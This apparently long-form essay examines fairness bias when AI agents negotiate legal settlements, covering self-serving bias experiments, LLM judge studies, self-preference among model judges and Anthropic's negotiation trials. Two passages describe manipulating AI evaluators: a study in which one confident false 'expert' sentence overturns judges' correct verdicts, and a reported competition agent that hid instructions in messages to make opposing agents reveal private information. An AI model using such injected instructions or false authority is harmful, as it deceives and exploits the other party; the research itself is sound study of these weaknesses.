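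Konow expected an impartial person to divide the money in proportion to the letters each student had prepared. The spectators came very close, giving on average 49.4 percent of the earnings to students who had contributed 49.1 percent. Students who divided their own pair's earnings had contributed 51.6 percent and kept 64.4 percent.

In another version, both students prepared the same number of letters, but one earned more per letter for no good reason, for example 75 cents against 25. Konow considered an equal split fair here, and 87 percent of the spectators chose it. The students with a stake, who always had the higher rate, kept 59.2 percent on average. Their choices also varied far more than the spectators', with a standard deviation of 19.6 percentage points against 5.6. This spread matters because an evaluator who is right on average but erratic is little help in a single dispute.

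Konow then had the students who had divided their own money divide the earnings of two strangers in the same unequal position. They gained nothing from this decision but still gave 55.8 percent to the stranger with the higher rate. He concludes that about 60 percent of the excess they had taken for themselves came from self-deception and the rest from selfishness. A person who has just judged her own case is therefore not impartial when she next judges a case between other people. This is another reason not to ask the motorcyclist's agent to step out of its role and act as judge.

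Only 24 to 36 people made each kind of decision, and they could judge by counting letters, whereas an accident file has no such obvious measure. Konow finds that people with a stake also show less bias when they have a clear standard. Gächter and Riedl told participants that, in the past, the winner of a quiz had earned twice as much as the loser. The winners and losers then disagreed about the winner's fair share by only 2.4 percentage points, compared with 19.8 in the 1995 motorcycle experiment. The motorcycle case also gave people much more to read, and so more to interpret in their own favour.

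An evaluator's figure might work as that kind of standard and bring the motorcyclist and the driver closer together. But Gächter and Riedl's participants heard about the two-to-one rule before they knew who would benefit from it. A motorcyclist who already hopes for $45,000 may decide that an evaluator's figure of $30,000 is wrong.

### A third agent with no client

With AI agents, one agent would represent the motorcyclist and another would represent the driver. Both would send their documents and arguments to a third model with no client, which would name a fair settlement.

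An impartial evaluator represents neither side, and its prompt contains no instruction to argue for anyone. It gives one figure where the representing agents gave two, so there is no role gap. Unlike an agent that learns its role late, it never rereads the file as someone's representative.

But the evaluator depends on what the two agents send it and may have preferences unrelated to the clients. Even if neither of these causes a problem, it still has to choose among several standards of fairness.

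### A record written by advocates

Suppose the motorcyclist's agent leaves out a witness who saw her speeding. An evaluator that weighs everything else correctly will still name too high a figure. The driver's agent will leave things out too, as partisan summaries tend to, but the two sets of omissions may not cancel out, because one side may have more documents or a better agent.

Missing information can make an unfair result look fair even to an impartial evaluator. In an experiment by Roth and Malouf that Konow reanalyses, pairs bargained over lottery tickets, with a prize of $3.75 for one player and $1.25 for the other. Their expected winnings would be equal if the player with the larger prize got 25 percent of the tickets. That player received 50 percent on average when the players knew only their own prizes, and 33.8 percent when both knew both prizes. An evaluator who knew about the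 tickets but not the prizes would probably also have recommended an even split.

The usual answer is to let the other side supply what was left out. The driver's agent has every reason to mention the witness, and the motorcyclist's agent has every reason to explain why the witness was too far away to judge her speed. A later lottery experiment by Roth and Murnighan supports this, since people used information when it helped them. Two players divided lottery tickets, with a $5 prize for one and a $20 prize for the other. If only the $20 player knew both prizes, the division hardly changed from when neither did. If only the $5 player knew both, the $20 player's share of the tickets fell from 48 to 36 percent.

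Asking one person to see both sides seems a poor substitute for an impartial evaluator. Konow reports that writing an essay arguing the opponent's case did not reduce participants' bias in the motorcycle experiments.

*OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Jeong and Lee, 2026) tested whether an advocate can correct for a one-sided record when a model is the judge. Models that predict criminal verdicts usually read a statement of facts written from the prosecution's point of view, and they tend to find defendants guilty. Jeong and Lee had a model judge each case in up to three steps: whether the act met the definition of an offence, whether something such as self-defence justified it, and whether the defendant was personally responsible. At each step the model gave an initial judgement, a second copy argued for the defence, and the first copy decided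 again. An acquittal at any step ended the case.

The test used 3,412 real judgments from South Korean criminal courts. The table shows each model's error rates, in percent, with the steps alone and with the full system.

| Model | Innocent defendants found guilty | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84.5 → 16.7 | 10.0 → 31.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.2 → 29.9 | 1.2 → 36.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.7 → 46.4 | 45.1 → 19.1 |

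For Qwen and Gemma, the full system greatly reduced wrongful convictions and increased wrongful acquittals by less. For Llama, it did the opposite, and a system built around a defence lawyer convicted more innocent people. (The paper's headline figure, a fall from 82.9 to 16.7 percent, compares the full system with a different, specially trained one.)

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the lawyer. Jeong and Lee removed only the lawyer in a test on another set of cases, where the innocent ones were artificial. With Qwen, the steps alone found 56.4 percent of innocent defendants guilty, the system without its lawyer 38.8 percent, and the full system 23.2 percent. The lawyer accounted for about half of the fall, but it also raised wrongful acquittals from 2.0 to 21.6 percent, which made the average of the two error rates slightly worse than without it. Jeong and Lee call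 the lawyer "a counterweight rather than a reasoning enhancer".

An opposing advocate can still be necessary when the record is one-sided. When a neutral critic replaced the lawyer, the system found 56.4 percent of innocent defendants guilty, which is worse than with no second agent. This is the best evidence here for letting opposing advocates argue before the evaluator, since the neutral critic mostly accepted the prosecution's account.

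But an advocate corrects a tilt only if it argues with the right amount of force. With a gentler version of the lawyer, 58.8 percent of the innocent Korean defendants were convicted, compared with 16.7 percent with the standard version. Only how hard the lawyer argued had changed. If settlement evaluators respond in the same way, the motorcyclist could gain thousands of dollars by having a more forceful agent than the driver's.

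Jeong and Lee accept the extra acquittals because a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrongful acquittal. A settlement has no such asymmetry, because the driver loses as much from a figure that is $10,000 too high as the motorcyclist loses from one that is $10,000 too low.

The three models in the table are small and old, and two larger commercial models benefited less. On the Korean cases, the full system reduced GPT-4.1 mini's wrongful convictions from 59.7 to 58.5 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 76.8 to 62.0 percent. The experiment also had only one live advocate, because the prosecution's side consisted of the written record. Two agents that can answer each other might balance the evidence better, or the evaluator might reward whichever argues more fluently.

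### The evaluator's own preferences

An evaluator with no client may still favour one of the agents. If the motorcyclist's agent runs on the same model as the evaluator and the driver's agent doesn't, self-preference could help the motorcyclist.

*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses a fairly similar arrangement. An agent represents a company such as an airline or hotel, a second model plays a dissatisfied customer, and a judge model that represents neither scores the finished conversation from 1 to 5. The judge makes a fairness judgement when it scores whether the remedy suited the failure and its effect on the customer. It also scores how the agent treated the customer and how well the agent ran the process.

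Four models scored the same conversations. Each judge's scores were put on a common scale and compared with the average of the other three judges. Every judge scored agents from its own model family most favourably. The excess was 0.27 standard deviations for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.19 for Qwen3-32B, 0.15 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.09 for GPT-5, and all four were statistically significant. Llama's excess is roughly a quarter of a point on the five-point scale.

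What matters to two parties is the difference between a judge's treatment of one agent and its treatment of the other. Suppose the motorcyclist's agent ran on Llama and the driver's on GPT-5. Each judge's scores for those two models, again compared with the other judges, would then give the motorcyclist the following advantage:

| Judge | Llama agent | GPT-5 agent | Advantage to the Llama agent |
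|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.27 | −0.22 | +0.49 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.11 | 0.00 | −0.11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −0.18 | +0.13 | −0.31 |
| GPT-5 | +0.03 | +0.09 | −0.06 |

The advantage with a Llama judge is nearly half a standard deviation. Choosing a judge from an unrelated family doesn't obviously solve the problem, since DeepSeek appears to favour the GPT-5 agent by 0.31. However, the method compares the judges only with one another, not with a neutral standard, so the four judges' figures for any one agent must add up to about zero. If only the Llama judge scores the Llama agent too high, the other three will appear to score it too low.

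The method can't show who is right about the conversations either, and it lacks the kind of statistical baseline Roytburg and colleagues used to separate self-preference from uncertainty. A judge may simply share its family's idea of good service. That would make little difference to the driver if his agent lost because the evaluator liked its style of argument less.

If both parties' agents run on the same model, any preference the evaluator has for that model should help them equally. This is easy to arrange in an experiment but not in real negotiations, where each party chooses its own agent.

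In complaint handling, the preferences were too small to change which agents ranked first and second. All four judges, including DeepSeek, ranked GPT-5 first among the service agents and DeepSeek second. Their absolute scores differed much more, with the Llama agent's conversations averaging 2.56 from DeepSeek and 3.65 from Llama. A judge that scores every agent too high can still rank them correctly, but an evaluator in a settlement has to set an amount, and a bias toward claimants would raise every award.

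People's ratings provide some reassurance about GPT-5's judgements. Three annotators scored 200 of the conversations, and their rankings of how appropriate the remedy was correlated at 0.77 on average. GPT-5's scores correlated with their combined ratings at 0.79 and differed from them by about 0.37 of a point. GPT-5's judgements were clearly not arbitrary, but this doesn't make it better than a human annotator, because combined ratings are easier to match than one person's.

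### One confident sentence

A remark about what somebody else has concluded can also mislead an evaluator. This might matter less if the evaluator can check the evidence itself. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four judge models on deciding whether another agent had completed a task, such as moving a database or fixing software. The judges could run code, query the database and open the files.

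The researchers first had each judge assess a task three times and took the majority verdict. They then repeated this with one added sentence claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict. Although this claim provided no evidence, it overturned up to 40 percent of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the kind of task. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had arrived safely but still marked the work as failed.

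In about 70 percent of such reversals by the two Claude judges, the model had investigated properly and stated the right conclusion before giving way to the supposed expert. The two open-weight judges more often made up support for the false verdict or stopped looking too early. Telling a judge to investigate more may not help, because the Claude judges changed their verdicts more often in the runs where they had investigated longest. (Hard cases may take longer and also be easier to get wrong, so the extra work need not have caused the reversals.)

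The wording of the sentence mattered. In a related test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a claim that something was true had far more effect than a request to check it. Claims attributed to an expert had more effect than those attributed to an earlier model judge, and "definitely" had more effect than "might". Even an offhand remark by someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one in ten correct verdicts.

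An ordinary advocate's letter has these features. The motorcyclist's agent might write that a retired judge has reviewed the file and values the claim at $60,000. That statement could be false, or it could be true but her lawyer had paid the judge. Either way, it might sway the evaluator more than the evidence justifies.

Brown and colleagues' experiment probably overstates the danger in one respect, because they usually placed the sentence in the evaluator's own instructions. Its effect was about half as large when it appeared in the middle of the record, where an advocate's claim would be. The experiment probably also understates the danger, because the judges could check whether the database was complete. An evaluator in a settlement cannot run a query to find out whether $60,000 is fair, so it has less evidence to weigh against a confident opinion. That is conjecture, although the researchers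 suspect that their judges gave way more often on tasks that were harder to verify.

A one-line warning not to defer to any earlier verdict reduced Sonnet's harmful reversals from 18 to 5 percent. But the false experts were sometimes right by accident, and the warning also reduced how often the added sentence corrected a wrong first verdict, from 30 to 12 percent. An evaluator that distrusts every expert will therefore miss some good advice, and in a lawsuit much of the useful evidence comes from experts hired by one side.

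### Impartial evaluators can disagree

In the pay study from the 1970s, two evaluators with no stake could have differed by more than $10 without favouring anyone, one by choosing equal hourly pay and the other by choosing equal total pay.

Economists have defined many such standards precisely. One of the best known is envy-freeness. A division is envy-free if nobody values another person's share more than their own.

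Suppose Ana and Ben are moving out of a flat and have to divide a sofa, a bicycle and a desk. Each gives the three items a total of 100 points:

| | Sofa | Bicycle | Desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 55 | 25 | 20 |
| Ben | 40 | 45 | 15 |

If Ana takes the sofa and Ben takes the rest, Ana gets 55 points by her own values and would get 45 from Ben's share. Ben gets 60 points by his own values and would get 40 from Ana's share. Neither wants to swap, so the division is envy-free, even though Ben gets more points. If Ana instead takes the bicycle and Ben takes the sofa and the desk, she gets 25 points and values his share at 75, so she envies him.

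If they owned only the sofa, and couldn't sell it or share it, one of them would have to envy the other. People who divide indivisible things therefore often need a weaker standard. One such standard is proportionality, which requires each of *n* people to receive at least 1/*n* of the total by their own values. For two people it is equivalent to envy-freeness, as long as the value of a share is the sum of the values of its items. With four people it is easier to meet, because someone with 30 percent of the total may still envy someone with 40.

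Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared the fairness standards of models and people in *Fair Like Us?*. Each model played one of four pirates dividing ten items and judged its own share. It answered the same questions, in the same order, as 150 people had. In some versions, the question was whether the share was acceptable. In others, the pirate could swap with somebody else, and the researchers counted a refusal as a judgement that the share was fair.

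The models usually applied a stricter standard of fairness than people did. When every share was visible, people accepted 86 percent of a set of divisions that met proportionality or a weaker standard, while GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted 19 percent. Most models were also more likely than people to call an envy-free division fair, so their judgements depended more on whether a division met that strict standard.

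Han and colleagues analysed the written reasoning of three models and found that the standard also depended on the question. When the models had to say whether a share was acceptable, they mostly checked it for proportionality or envy, depending on how much they knew about the other pirates' values. When they could swap, they mostly considered what they would gain, unless the division was already envy-free. Acceptance rates also changed with the question. DeepSeek-R1 called its share fair 25 percent of the time when asked if it was acceptable and 46 percent of the time when offered a swap.

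People were even more sensitive to which question they were asked, at 73 percent against 31. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the study, barely changed, at 30 and 26 percent. Still, the same evaluator might apply different standards when asked "is $32,000 acceptable?" and "what amount would be fair?" If the motorcyclist's agent asks one question and the driver's agent asks the other, both can get an impartial answer that suits them.

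Han and colleagues argue that a stricter rule isn't safer, because a model that holds out for an ideal division may reject agreements that the people concerned would have accepted. An evaluator that called $32,000 unfair because it fell slightly short of an ideal could likewise reject a settlement that the motorcyclist would have accepted.

These models were judging their own shares, though, and the researchers leave the judgements of impartial observers to future work. A pirate who rejects a share may have high standards of fairness or may just want more treasure. In the swaps, most of the models never gave up value to benefit someone else, while quite a few people did. An evaluator with no share of its own might therefore be less strict than these results suggest.

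### What a sound test would compare

Comparing the two representing agents with an evaluator is not enough to identify these problems, because the evaluator may be wrong too. A better test would have several judges assess the same case and would vary what the evaluator reads. Here is an example with invented figures for the motorcycle case:

| Who judges | What they read | Fair settlement |
|---|---|---|
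| Motorcyclist's agent | Full file | $45,000 |
| Driver's agent | Full file | $28,000 |
| Same model, no client | Full file | $30,000 |
| Same model, no client | The two agents' submissions | $34,000 |
| Different model, no client | Full file | $37,000 |
| Disinterested people (median) | Full file | $35,000 |

The role gap is $17,000, as before. Without a client, the same model's figure is $4,000 higher when it reads the agents' submissions than when it reads the full file, so the submissions together favoured the motorcyclist. The two models' figures differ by $7,000 although neither model has a client and both read the same pages. That difference comes from the models, so removing the role can't eliminate it.

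The experimenter would repeat this over many cases and several runs, and swap the models behind the two agents. If the evaluator's figure rises whenever the motorcyclist's agent is from the evaluator's own model family, self-preference is a likely cause, though a model may also write more persuasively for evaluators from its own family. Having a second evaluator from another family read the same submissions would help distinguish these explanations. The experimenter would also plant a false expert opinion in one side's submission, and in the other side's in a separate run, to measure how easily a confident sentence moves the award. The fairness question has to be worded the same way in every run except those that test the wording.

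Panelists need the same file, no role and a fixed fee, like Konow's spectators. Each case also needs enough panelists for a precise average. If their answers had a standard deviation of $12,000, the average of 36 answers would have a standard error of $2,000, small enough to detect a $10,000 error by the evaluator but not a $2,000 one.

A larger panel would make the average more precise but would not make its members agree. If the middle half of their answers ranged from $28,000 to $42,000, both evaluators' figures in the table would fall within the ordinary range of impartial opinion. So would the figure from the driver's agent, even though it was working for a client.

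## What a tilted judgement costs, and whether a representative should be impartial

Impartial people can disagree by thousands of dollars about a fair settlement, so whether a $17,000 gap between two agents does harm depends on how they use their figures. If each agent rejects offers worse than what it calls fair, both principals may pay for a dispute that neither needed. The evidence for this cost comes from people, while the evidence on AI agents concerns prices and swapped books and is more relevant to how partial a representative should be.

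### Strikes over fifteen cents

Thompson and Loewenstein gave 42 MBA students a five-page file on a small steel company and had them negotiate a wage in pairs, one for the union and one for management. Before bargaining, each student privately wrote down a fair wage from the standpoint of a neutral third party. Their course grade depended on the deal they reached and not on this answer. They then exchanged written offers, one per simulated day, without speaking. If they had no agreement after two days, a strike began. For a strike of *D* days, the costs were:

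union's cost = $50,000 × *D* + $5,000 × *D*²

management's cost = $100,000 × *D* + $15,000 × *D*²

Each dollar on the wage above $10 was worth $4 million to the union and cost management $5 million. On average, the union's negotiators thought $10.61 was fair and management's thought $10.46 was. The average strike lasted 7.4 days. The study's formulas give the value of each side's fair wage with no strike and after a strike of seven days:

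| Outcome | Union's net gain | Management's net loss |
|---|---|---|
| $10.46, no strike | $1.84 million | $2.30 million |
| $10.61, no strike | $2.44 million | $3.05 million |
| $10.46 after seven days | $1.25 million | $3.74 million |
| $10.61 after seven days | $1.85 million | $4.49 million |

Management would have lost less by immediately agreeing to the wage the union thought fair than by getting the wage management thought fair after a week-long strike. The union would have gained almost nothing by striking for a week to get $10.61 instead of accepting $10.46 immediately.

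Pairs that disagreed more about fairness had longer strikes. The estimated relationship was:

strike days = 5.4 + 13.6 × (union's fair wage − management's fair wage)

The average gap of 15 cents is therefore associated with about two extra days of strike, which cost the two sides roughly $800,000 combined. But the formula also predicts a strike of more than five days for a pair who agree on what is fair. Two people who can't talk may need several rounds to find out what the other will accept. Differences in the fairness gap accounted for about a quarter of the variation in strike length.

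A second experiment, with 90 pairs, used a dispute between a teachers' union and a school board. Half of the pairs named a fair salary before bargaining and half afterwards. The gap between the two sides' figures was $355 in the first group and $170 in the second. The correlation between the gap and the length of the strike was 0.50 in the first group and 0.07 in the second. The early answers can't have been a reaction to a long strike, so the result supports the idea that disagreement about fairness prolongs strikes. It isn't proof, because writing down a figure may have made some people feel bound to it.

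Some pairs also received a sheet of background events, such as cuts to classroom assistance and new help with tuition fees, which a separate group had judged neutral. But only 22 percent of the pairs who read it settled at the obvious midpoint of $25,000, compared with 43 percent of the others. Teachers who read it named a fair salary about $150 higher than teachers who didn't, yet their strikes didn't last longer. This counts less against the theory than it seems to, because the estimated relationship implies that another $150 of disagreement would lengthen a strike by less than a day, too little to detect with 90 pairs.

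After bargaining, the negotiators who had read the sheet listed the facts they remembered. On average, they recalled 4.2 facts that favoured their own side and 3.5 that favoured the other, but they didn't rate their own side's facts as more important. The interns in Bonn, by contrast, had given less weight to inconvenient evidence. If selective memory is part of the cause, an agent has some protection that people lack when it keeps the whole file in its context, but not when it works from its own notes.

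### Choosing the comparison

Professional negotiators have more at stake than students, and more experience. Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996), in *Choosing the Wrong Pond*, studied contract talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Both sides refer to salaries in "comparable" districts, which leaves them to decide which districts count. The researchers' survey and field data supported two predictions: that the districts on the unions' lists would pay more than those on the boards' lists, and that strikes would be more common where the two lists were further apart.

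This is the best evidence that the laboratory pattern also occurs where people's jobs and pay depend on the result. It is less clear that the lists were sincere judgements rather than advocacy, because a union official who has spent months citing well-paid districts may name the same ones in a survey out of habit or loyalty. The strikes could also have come first, if years of bad relations lead both sides to choose more extreme comparisons.

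An AI agent has similar freedom when it values a claim. Suppose the motorcyclist's agent finds forty earlier settlements, twelve for a broken leg like hers and the rest for somewhat milder or more serious injuries. If her agent counts the more serious injuries as comparable and the driver's agent counts the milder ones, they can reach different fair amounts even though each reports an accurate average. We don't yet know whether agents choose comparisons this way, but an experimenter could check by asking each agent to list its comparisons before it names a figure.

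### Two good offers, both refused

The two agents can fail to settle even if they agree about what a court will do. Suppose both expect an award of $36,000, and a trial would cost each side another $12,000 in legal fees. After a trial, the motorcyclist would be left with $24,000 and the driver would have paid $48,000. Any settlement between those amounts is better for both of them than a trial.

The motorcyclist's agent thinks $45,000 is fair and offers to settle for $42,000. The driver's agent thinks $28,000 is fair and offers $31,000. Each will move up to $5,000 from the amount it thinks is fair to reach a deal, so the motorcyclist's agent will accept no less than $40,000 and the driver's agent will pay no more than $33,000. Each rejects the other's offer as unfair, and they go to trial.

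If the court awards the expected $36,000, the motorcyclist ends up with $7,000 less than the offer her agent refused. The driver pays $6,000 more than the offer his agent refused. More generally, if *t*_A and *t*_B are the amounts by which each agent will depart from its own fair figure, they can settle only when

role gap ≤ *t*_A + *t*_B

Here the gap is $17,000 and the two allowances add up to $10,000. Agents that cared only about their principals' money would settle despite the gap, because they would compare each offer with the result of a trial. A biased judgement therefore leads to an impasse only if the agent, or a client who takes its advice, acts on it.

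### The case for partiality

Many people would say that none of this makes partiality a fault, because the motorcyclist hired a representative, not a judge. Only her own agent has a duty to look after her. If it gives both sides' interests equal weight while the driver's agent considers only his, nobody in the negotiation favours her, and she has paid for a representative who leaves her worse off.

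Suppose $36,000 is a fair settlement and negotiations tend to finish halfway between the opening positions. If the motorcyclist's agent opens at $56,000 and the driver's at $16,000, they settle at $36,000. If her agent opens at $36,000 because that is fair, and his still opens at $16,000, they settle at $26,000. Her agent's impartiality has cost her $10,000 and made the result less fair.

Partial representatives can also make up for differences between their clients. An insurer handles thousands of claims and knows what they usually settle for, while an injured motorcyclist may not know this and may be grateful for the first offer. A representative that starts from her side of the case will look for lost wages and future treatment that she didn't think to mention. When several standards of fairness are defensible, she can reasonably expect her agent to argue for the one that suits her and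 leave the driver's agent to argue for another. In Jeong and Lee's courtroom experiment, a defence lawyer challenged a one-sided record more effectively than a neutral critic did, which gives some support to the case for partial representatives.

This is a good defence of what an agent demands, but it doesn't explain why the agent should also believe the demand is fair or tell its client that it is. In the simple bargain, the motorcyclist does well because her agent opens at $56,000, which it can do while knowing that $36,000 is fair. If it also comes to believe that $56,000 is fair, she gains nothing more and may lose a good settlement.

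### Candid to the client, careful with the truth to others

Legal ethics already separates advising a client from dealing with other people on the client's behalf. Rule 2.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, on which most US states base their own rules, requires a lawyer to exercise independent professional judgement and give candid advice, even when the client won't like it. Rule 4.1 forbids a lawyer from knowingly making false statements of material fact or law to others. Lawyers still have room to bargain. According to the official commentary, estimates of what a claim is worth and statements about what settlement a client would accept are, by convention, ordinarily not treated as statements of material fact.

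Under rules like these, the motorcyclist's agent could tell the driver's agent that her claim is worth $90,000, but it could not invent a witness. If she asked it privately about an offer of $31,000, it would have to tell her that she would probably do worse in court.

The separation answers the argument for partiality but solves only part of the problem of bias. A lawyer who knows that a claim is worth $36,000 and tells the client $45,000 has broken the duty of candour. If the lawyer sincerely believes in the $45,000 after weeks of preparing the case, the advice is candid but still bad. The students in Eigen and Listokin's mock appeals seem to have been in that second position. The duty to exercise independent judgement covers it in principle, but people can't easily comply with a duty when they don't notice that they are failing it. An AI agent's instructions have the same limit, since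 a rule of candour can correct bias that comes from obedience but not a judgement that has itself changed.

Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. Its honesty rules apply to sincere assertions but not to arguing a side. This is close to the lawyers' division, although being considerate goes beyond what Rule 4.1 requires.

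OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, concentrates on honesty towards the user. In its 2025 versions, the honesty rule didn't require a model to refuse every task that involves misleading somebody else, such as planning a bluff in a board game. The rules on harm covered the serious cases. Under the Spec, a model also shouldn't change its factual answers to suit the user's opinion. If that rule extended to fairness judgements, an agent would have to give the motorcyclist and the driver the same figure. But these rules describe what developers want, and their models may not follow them.

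### A market where weaker agents cost people money

The most detailed public account of agents bargaining for real people is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco let Claude agents buy and sell personal belongings for them, such as a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices and in what style. The agents negotiated in a chat channel and closed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

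Those deals came from a market in which every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. The company also ran three other versions of the market with the same people and goods, for comparison only. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, and nobody knew who had which. On average, for the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers, each about a fifth of the $12 median price. One buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 for the same bicycle when Haiku did.

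Afterwards, the employees rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 as balanced. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Nobody asked the agents what they thought was fair, so the experiment isn't evidence about their fairness judgements.

Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. That is plausible, particularly since participants saw the results of all four markets before completing the survey. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. But the ratings may also have been correct. Few people would call $12 fair for a second-hand lamp and $14.50 unfair, so a weaker agent can lose someone money on a deal that is still fair. An average near 4 could also hide some unfair deals, because a 2 and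 a 6 average to 4.

On either reading, asking clients whether their deals seem fair is a poor way to learn how well their agents served them. A motorcyclist is even worse placed to judge, because she sees only one settlement and has no second market to compare it with. If her agent's advice were biased, she probably couldn't tell from her own sense of fairness, which might well be biased in the same way.

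The market was also a small test of hard bargaining. Some people asked for friendly agents, and others told theirs to open with very low offers. Items from aggressive sellers went for about $6 more, but those sellers had also wanted about $26 more to begin with. After accounting for that, Anthropic found no significant benefit from aggressive instructions for sellers or buyers. However, participants chose their own instructions, so those who asked for aggression may have differed in other ways.

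### Ruthless and considerate agents

A second experiment assigned the instructions more systematically. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) describes an exchange in which employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. Each person chatted briefly with Claude about their reading, and an agent then tried to trade for a book they would enjoy. According to the French technology site Clubic, 201 employees took part. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half also had to make sure everyone went home with a book.

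The considerate agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as the ruthless ones. A defender of partiality would worry that they gave up some of their principals' benefit for strangers. But the average loss was small. On a scale from 0 to 1, ruthless agents did better by only 0.02, while agents running on Opus did better than those on Haiku by 0.12. Anthropic reran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions and likewise found that the choice of model mattered more than the instructions.

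The score came from Claude's ranking of the books for each person, which didn't always match the person's own. Participants also ranked ten books themselves, and the agents' rankings agreed with theirs on the order of 61 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. A ruthless agent was therefore pursuing what it believed its principal wanted, and was often mistaken. Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortcomings to what the agents didn't know about people, and less to how they traded.

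An agent that considers the other side's interests also gives up less in a book exchange than in a lawsuit. Two people can each prefer the other's novel, so a trade can help both. Once the motorcyclist and the driver have decided to settle, every extra dollar she receives comes from him. An agent that cared equally about both could leave her worse off by far more than 0.02 on a comparable scale. The gain they still share is the saving in legal fees, which an agent can pursue without being generous.

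Ruthlessness may not even help the person an agent represents. Michelle Vaccaro, now at Harvard Business School, analysed more than 180,000 negotiations between agents in a competition at MIT, over matters such as rental and employment contracts. According to Realtid's Swedish news report *AI ska förhandla din lön*, warm and empathetic agents consistently did better than cold and ruthless ones. But Clubic reports that one of the most successful agents hid instructions in its messages that made opponents reveal private information. A human lawyer who tricked an opponent this way would clearly be in trouble, but judging an agent only by the deals it wins does nothing to discourage such tricks.

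### Asking lawyers for norms

Anthropic seems to regard the lawyer as a useful model. In October 2026 the Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* described the company's work on rules for such agents. According to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, two people familiar with the company's thinking said it was consulting law firms to learn how lawyers represent a client while respecting fair outcomes. The company was also considering how often an agent should ask its user for guidance and how far it should trust the other side's agent. Anthropic declined to comment, so the report relies on unnamed sources.

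How often an agent consults its user affects whether the lawyers' division can work. A lawyer takes an offer to the client, gives candid advice and lets the client decide. The agents in Project Deal did none of this, because they settled everything themselves. Anthropic notes that it doesn't recommend deploying agents that way. When an agent never reports back, the client has no chance to question its view of what is fair, which affects her only through the offers it accepts or refuses.

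Anthropic has also explored signed documents that would set out a user's instructions and the rules an agent must follow. Clubic compares them to the mandate in French law, which gives one person the power to act for another within fixed limits. Such a document could state the lowest settlement an agent may accept without asking, and require a candid assessment before the client refuses an offer. It would limit what the agent does with a biased judgement but wouldn't correct the judgement.

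Realtid reports that Anthropic's researchers compare agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price and pass an examination before they can practise. The researchers suggest that agents may need similar certification and a test of whether they have understood their clients. That test makes sense for books, where the agents' main weakness was not knowing what people liked. But in a dispute over money, the motorcyclist's agent could understand what she wants and still be wrong about what her claim is worth.
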